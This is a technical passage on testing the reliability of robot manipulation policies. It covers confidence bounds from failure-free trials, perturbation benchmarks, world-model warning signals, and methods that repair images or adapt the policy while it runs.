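Suppose a policy completes 50 independent trials without a failure. If it really fails with probability p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is 5.8 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 5.8 per cent. For n trials without a failure, the bound is

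p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and the number of trials needed for a given bound is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one trial fails, bounding the failure rate at 1 per cent takes 473 trials instead of 299. Even that bound may be too loose, since a robot that does 1,000 jobs a day would fail about ten times a day at that rate.

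The calculation assumes independent trials, and repeated trials in front of the same background aren't independent. Suppose the tester runs 300 trials on ten backgrounds, 30 on each. If the background alone decides whether the policy fails, the other 29 trials on each add nothing. The tester has in effect run ten trials, and the bound is 26 per cent instead of 1. Usually the starting position and other details matter too. A rough guide for such cases is the effective number of trials

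n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per background and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two trials on the same one. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 trials to about 77, with a bound of 3.8 per cent. In a simulator, where a new background costs almost nothing, it is better to use each one once.

The bound applies only to the population of scenes the tester sampled, so 299 successes in front of random holiday photographs give no guarantee for a warehouse at night, and more trials with such photographs would not help.

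### What clean scores hide

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven vision-language-action models on the 40 LIBERO tasks under 22 perturbations. Each perturbation has three levels of severity. Ten of them affect the camera image, and the others affect the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, the execution of its actions, or the objects in the scene. The policies had their ordinary LIBERO training, and the perturbations appeared only in the test. The table gives percentages of successful trials and the share of clean success that each policy retained:

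| Policy | Clean | Perturbed | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 65% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60% |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 53% |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50% |

AVA-VLA succeeds in 95 per cent of clean trials and CogACT in 94 per cent, but under perturbations CogACT leads by 58.33 to 49.67 per cent. The clean lead is only two successes (190 against 188 out of 200), too few to rank the two policies, while the perturbed scores come from 13,200 trials per policy. Apart from CogACT, the seven policies rank in much the same order in clean and perturbed scenes. The clean scores mainly fail to show how large the differences are under perturbations. TBD-VLA, for example, leads AVA-VLA by half a point in clean scenes and by almost ten points in perturbed ones.

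The table also shows why a ratio should be reported with the absolute score. UniVLA and AVA-VLA retain about the same share of their clean success, but AVA-VLA completes ten more tasks in every hundred. The company can use the ratio to see how far a clean test overstates performance, but the customer will notice the success rate.

Averages over perturbations hide much larger failures on individual ones. π0.5 has the best average, but it retains 67 per cent of its clean success under mild motion blur, 36 per cent under medium blur and 0.5 per cent under strong blur. TBD-VLA stays near 68 per cent at all three levels, so it would be the better choice for a camera that shakes. However, TBD-VLA retains only 0.5 per cent when the policy receives no information about the arm's position, while π0.5 does about as well as when only a tenth of the readings are missing. π0.5 would therefore be the better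 choice for a robot whose position sensors may cut out. OpenVLA-OFT fails almost completely when the instruction contains a single irrelevant clause, though it retains about two thirds of its success under some other changes of wording.

The pooled score also depends on how the perturbations are weighted. They all count equally, so the ten visual ones make up 45 per cent of the score, whether or not they are common where the robot will work. None of the ten introduces a new background or object colour, so LIBERO-MOR can supplement LIBERO-Plus but can't replace it as a test of the distractions in V-D4RL.

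Even the least harmful perturbation, extra objects on the table, reduces the policies' success rate by an average of 22 per cent of its clean value. TBD-VLA loses about a third of its successes at the mildest blur and hardly any more at the strongest. Some of the loss might therefore come from something that all perturbed runs share, such as a difference in how the test software handles them. Running that software with every perturbation's strength set to zero would show whether it does, and any similar test should include such a run.

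### Several changes at once

Chen and colleagues applied one perturbation at a time, but a new building usually changes the walls, the light and the clutter together. In the Distracting Control Suite, an agent facing three distractions at once scored a third of what their separate effects predicted, so testers can't estimate the combined harm by multiplying the results of separate tests.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 28 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms. It tests each of 19 perturbation factors alone over 200 episodes per task, including table and background textures, lighting, camera position, object size and wording. A condition called "All" applies them together. This is a useful stress test, but a failure in it is hard to diagnose because the factors include changes to the instruction and starting positions as well as to appearance.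 A condition that combined only the visual changes would be more informative about distraction.

The benchmark also provides a clearer reversal than the one between AVA-VLA and CogACT. Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that they trained only on the benchmark's own demonstrations. Without perturbations, ACT succeeded in 29 per cent of one-armed trials and 45 per cent of two-armed ones, while π0.5 succeeded in 21 and 13 per cent. Under visual changes, ACT's success rate fell by about 29 points on average with either robot, and π0.5's fell by 8 to 10. These averages leave out tasks that the policy rarely solved without changes. π0.5 had fewer points to lose, which exaggerates its advantage. Morgan and colleagues suspect that π0.5's larger image encoder and pretraining on web data explain the rest.

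They also checked the simulation against a real arm, with one ACT policy, five tasks and seven conditions. Simulated success explained about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49), and the fitted line was

simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1

in percentage points. A policy that succeeds half the time on the real arm would thus score about 58 per cent in simulation. The simulator predicted the relative effect of each perturbation better, with an average error of 12 points in the retained share. It can therefore help a company find out which changes are dangerous, but the final success rate has to come from real trials. Morgan and colleagues ran 20 of these per task and condition, and even 20 successes out of 20 would leave a possible failure rate of 14 per cent.

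### Disagreement as a warning

No test covers every scene, so it would help if an agent could detect when a scene was causing it problems. A world model seems well suited to this because it constantly makes predictions that can be checked against the next camera image. Offline DreamerV2 already measures its uncertainty by the disagreement among its seven prediction networks, which it uses as a penalty during training.

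Lu and colleagues measured this disagreement on 1,024 states from the random walker data, using models trained on five datasets:

| Training data | Mean disagreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.223 | 0.040 |
| Mixed | 0.226 | 0.035 |
| Medium | 0.341 | 0.034 |
| Medium-expert | 0.338 | 0.034 |
| Expert | 0.262 | 0.020 |

Disagreement is much lower for the model trained on expert walking than for the one trained on medium data. It should be highest for the expert model, because its training data contain hardly any examples of a walker flailing on the ground. Lu and colleagues suggest that the networks may miss something because they predict only the stochastic part of the latent state, not the memory.

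The result rules out using one fixed alarm threshold for all models. The expert model may still have a usable alarm, because an alarm would compare the model's disagreement with its normal level on expert states, which the table does not include.

A new background can also make disagreement between the prediction networks misleading. The networks receive only the latent state that the encoder produces from the image. If the encoder turns an unfamiliar image into a familiar latent state with the wrong posture, all seven networks' predictions may agree, and the error may go undetected. False alarms are also possible. Wan and colleagues found that Offline DreamerV2's disagreement followed the background video more than the cheetah's movements, so an alarm might sound whenever an unusual car drove past.

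### Prediction error as a warning

An agent can also wait for the next image and measure how wrong its prediction was, rather than check whether several networks agree. Maes and colleagues tested how well this error separates successful plans from failed ones in Push-T. They ran 256 trials in each of four settings: expert recordings from the training data, expert recordings held out from it, recordings of random actions, and random actions with changes in colour, shape, size and background. The average error rose as the settings became less familiar. Within each setting, however, the errors of successful and failed trials largely overlapped for both LeWorldModel and PLDM.

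Prediction error may help detect that a whole site differs from the training data, but it is a poor guide to whether the current attempt will fail. Suppose a policy fails in 5 of 100 trials, and an alarm goes off in 4 of those failures and in 19 of the 95 successes. The alarm catches most of the failures, but 19 of its 23 alerts are false, so operators would soon start to ignore it.

The overlap is understandable because the size of an error does not show whether it matters. A model that predicts the old wall colour makes a large error that may not affect the plan, while one that misplaces the block by a centimetre makes a tiny error that may cause the push to miss. An encoder that misreads the current and next images in the same way can also produce a small error while being wrong about both.

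### Is hallucination predictable?

Hansen and Wang (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but differ from what really happens. In one of their examples, a model given an unfamiliar maze redraws it with the walls of a maze from its training data. Lu and colleagues saw a similar error when Offline DreamerV2's decoder drew its training background in a new scene, but errors about a maze's walls matter more because the walls determine where an agent can go.

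They trained a model with 350 million parameters, similar to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks and computed three warning signals:

- The round-trip error: the model decodes its predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again, and measures the distance between the two latent states. A prediction unlike anything in the training data tends not to survive the trip.
- Instability: the model generates each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and the signal measures how much the result still changes in the later steps.
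- Variation between seeds: the model repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures the spread.

All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the scene's usual amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with the error in the predicted video was about 0.80 in absolute value. None of the signals requires labels or further training, and the model can compute them before it acts.

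Hansen and Wang's results mostly do not conflict with those on Push-T, because the two studies tried to predict different things. Hansen and Wang's signals predict errors in the imagined video, while Maes and colleagues found that prediction error is a weak predictor of success. A signal can therefore predict these errors well but still predict failure poorly.

Hansen and Wang's own results on ten tasks that were absent from pretraining support this reading. They fine-tuned the model on 50 episodes per task from different sources, then used it for planning. The video score is in decibels relative to simply repeating the last frame, and the task score runs from 0 to 1:

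| Fine-tuning data | Round-trip error | Video score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Robot does nothing | 1.49 | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 1.20 | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen to raise the round-trip error | 1.14 | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert | 1.13 | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | 1.00 | +3.9 | 0.36 |

Among the fine-tuned models, those with lower round-trip error had equal or higher task scores. The model without fine-tuning predicted videos that were far less accurate than a frozen picture, but it planned better than two models with much more accurate videos. Each task had only three episodes, so these scores are imprecise and the exact order may not hold.

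The results may also differ because the correlation of 0.80 pools sequences from 200 tasks, and part of it could reflect that some tasks are harder to predict than others. Maes and colleagues had to separate good from bad attempts at a single task, as a warning in operation must also do.

The ensemble result is compatible with both studies. Hansen and Wang compared one broadly trained model's readings across many situations, while Lu and colleagues compared several narrowly trained models on the same states. None of the three studies measured how a warning signal behaves when a familiar task appears in front of a new background and some attempts succeed. Push-T with new canvas colours would be a convenient way to test this.

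### Removing unfamiliar objects before planning

A warning is useful only if the robot can respond to it. The robot can stop and call a person, which is safe in many jobs but expensive if alarms are frequent. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, try to repair the image instead. For their robot arm in a toy kitchen, an imitation policy proposes several plans, DINO-WM predicts the outcome of each as a video, and a vision-language model picks the best one.

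Unfamiliar objects tend to melt or vanish in the predicted videos, which the method uses to detect them. The world model first predicts the result of a harmless, familiar movement, and GPT-4o identifies the objects that become distorted in the video. Other networks remove these objects from the camera image and fill in the gaps, and the world model predicts the outcome of each plan from the cleaned image. The method then pastes the objects back into the predicted videos at the right depth, so the vision-language model can reject plans in which the arm would hit them.

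With unfamiliar objects in view, the unmodified world model predicted in one case that a failed attempt to pick up a green pepper would succeed, and in another it erased the pepper. The repair raised the similarity between predicted and real images from 0.51 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, but much of this gain comes from pasting the real objects back. Similarity for the familiar parts of the scene alone, a fairer measure of how much the predictions improved, rose from 0.63 to 0.79. In the most favourable case, task success tripled.

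The method covers only stationary objects and background elements. It can cut out a parcel, but it can't correct for dim light or a tilted camera. In the predicted videos, the gripper can pass through a pasted object. Chen and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the robot should reject any plan that touches such an object, but a robot that follows this rule can't push a parcel out of the way. If GPT-4o flagged the pepper as a distraction, the robot would presumably plan as though its target did not exist. The experiment also did not meet the conditions for a fair test, because the team used pictures from the test environment to tune the network that turns predictions into images.

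### Adapting the policy while it runs

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SALT, a method that changes the policy instead of the image. SALT uses the overlap between the policy's successive plans. Suppose a policy predicts six actions, carries out three, and then predicts six more. The three unused actions cover the same moments as the first three of the new plan. If the camera fogs up between the two predictions, the unused actions were predicted from a clear image.

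SALT takes the unused actions from the policy's previous plan as a training target. When the image features change more between predictions than they did in normal runs, SALT adjusts a small part of the network so that the policy's plan from the corrupted image moves closer to the previous one. The policy then predicts again, and the unused part of the new plan becomes the next target. In 1,000 situations at the start of a disruption, the old plan was typically closer than the new one to what the policy would have done with a clear image, at about half the distance.

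Lee and colleagues tested two policies on ten LIBERO tasks with severe image damage that began during the task. BID, one of the comparison methods, leaves the network unchanged and selects plans that agree with the unused actions. Self-training uses the policy's current prediction as its target:

| Condition | SmolVLA: unchanged | BID | Self-training | SALT | GR00T N1.7: unchanged | BID | Self-training | SALT |
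|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 55.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.5 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 50.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| Average of five kinds of damage | 43.9 | 46.0 | 42.9 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 63.1 | 56.8 | 66.0 |

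The average gains of 9.3 and 7.3 points each come from 1,000 damaged trials and are too large to be chance. Each condition has only 200 trials, so gains of two points or less, such as SmolVLA's under glass blur, may be noise. With GR00T, BID achieves more than half of SALT's average gain without training. Self-training did harm on average. For example, it lowered GR00T's success under glass blur from 40.0 to 32.5 per cent. A policy that learns from its own corrupted predictions can reinforce its mistakes.

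On a real robot arm, SALT raised average task progress from 0.46 to 0.61 when Lee and colleagues digitally corrupted the images, and from 0.51 to 0.62 when they switched off the lights or covered a camera. The progress score gives credit for partly finished tasks, so these figures are not success rates.

SALT depends on the robot starting in a familiar scene. A robot switched on in front of an unfamiliar wall has no earlier plan to follow, and the detector may not react because nothing changes suddenly. Both agents in V-D4RL were in this situation, since the distraction was there from the first frame. The detector might miss slow changes such as nightfall for the same reason. And if someone moves the target just as the light changes, the old plan leads to the wrong place.

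Adaptation also complicates testing because, after the first update, the robot no longer runs the policy that passed the 299 trials. The trials therefore have to include the detector and the updates, with disruptions that begin at different times and enough undisturbed runs to show how false alarms affect a policy that was working well.
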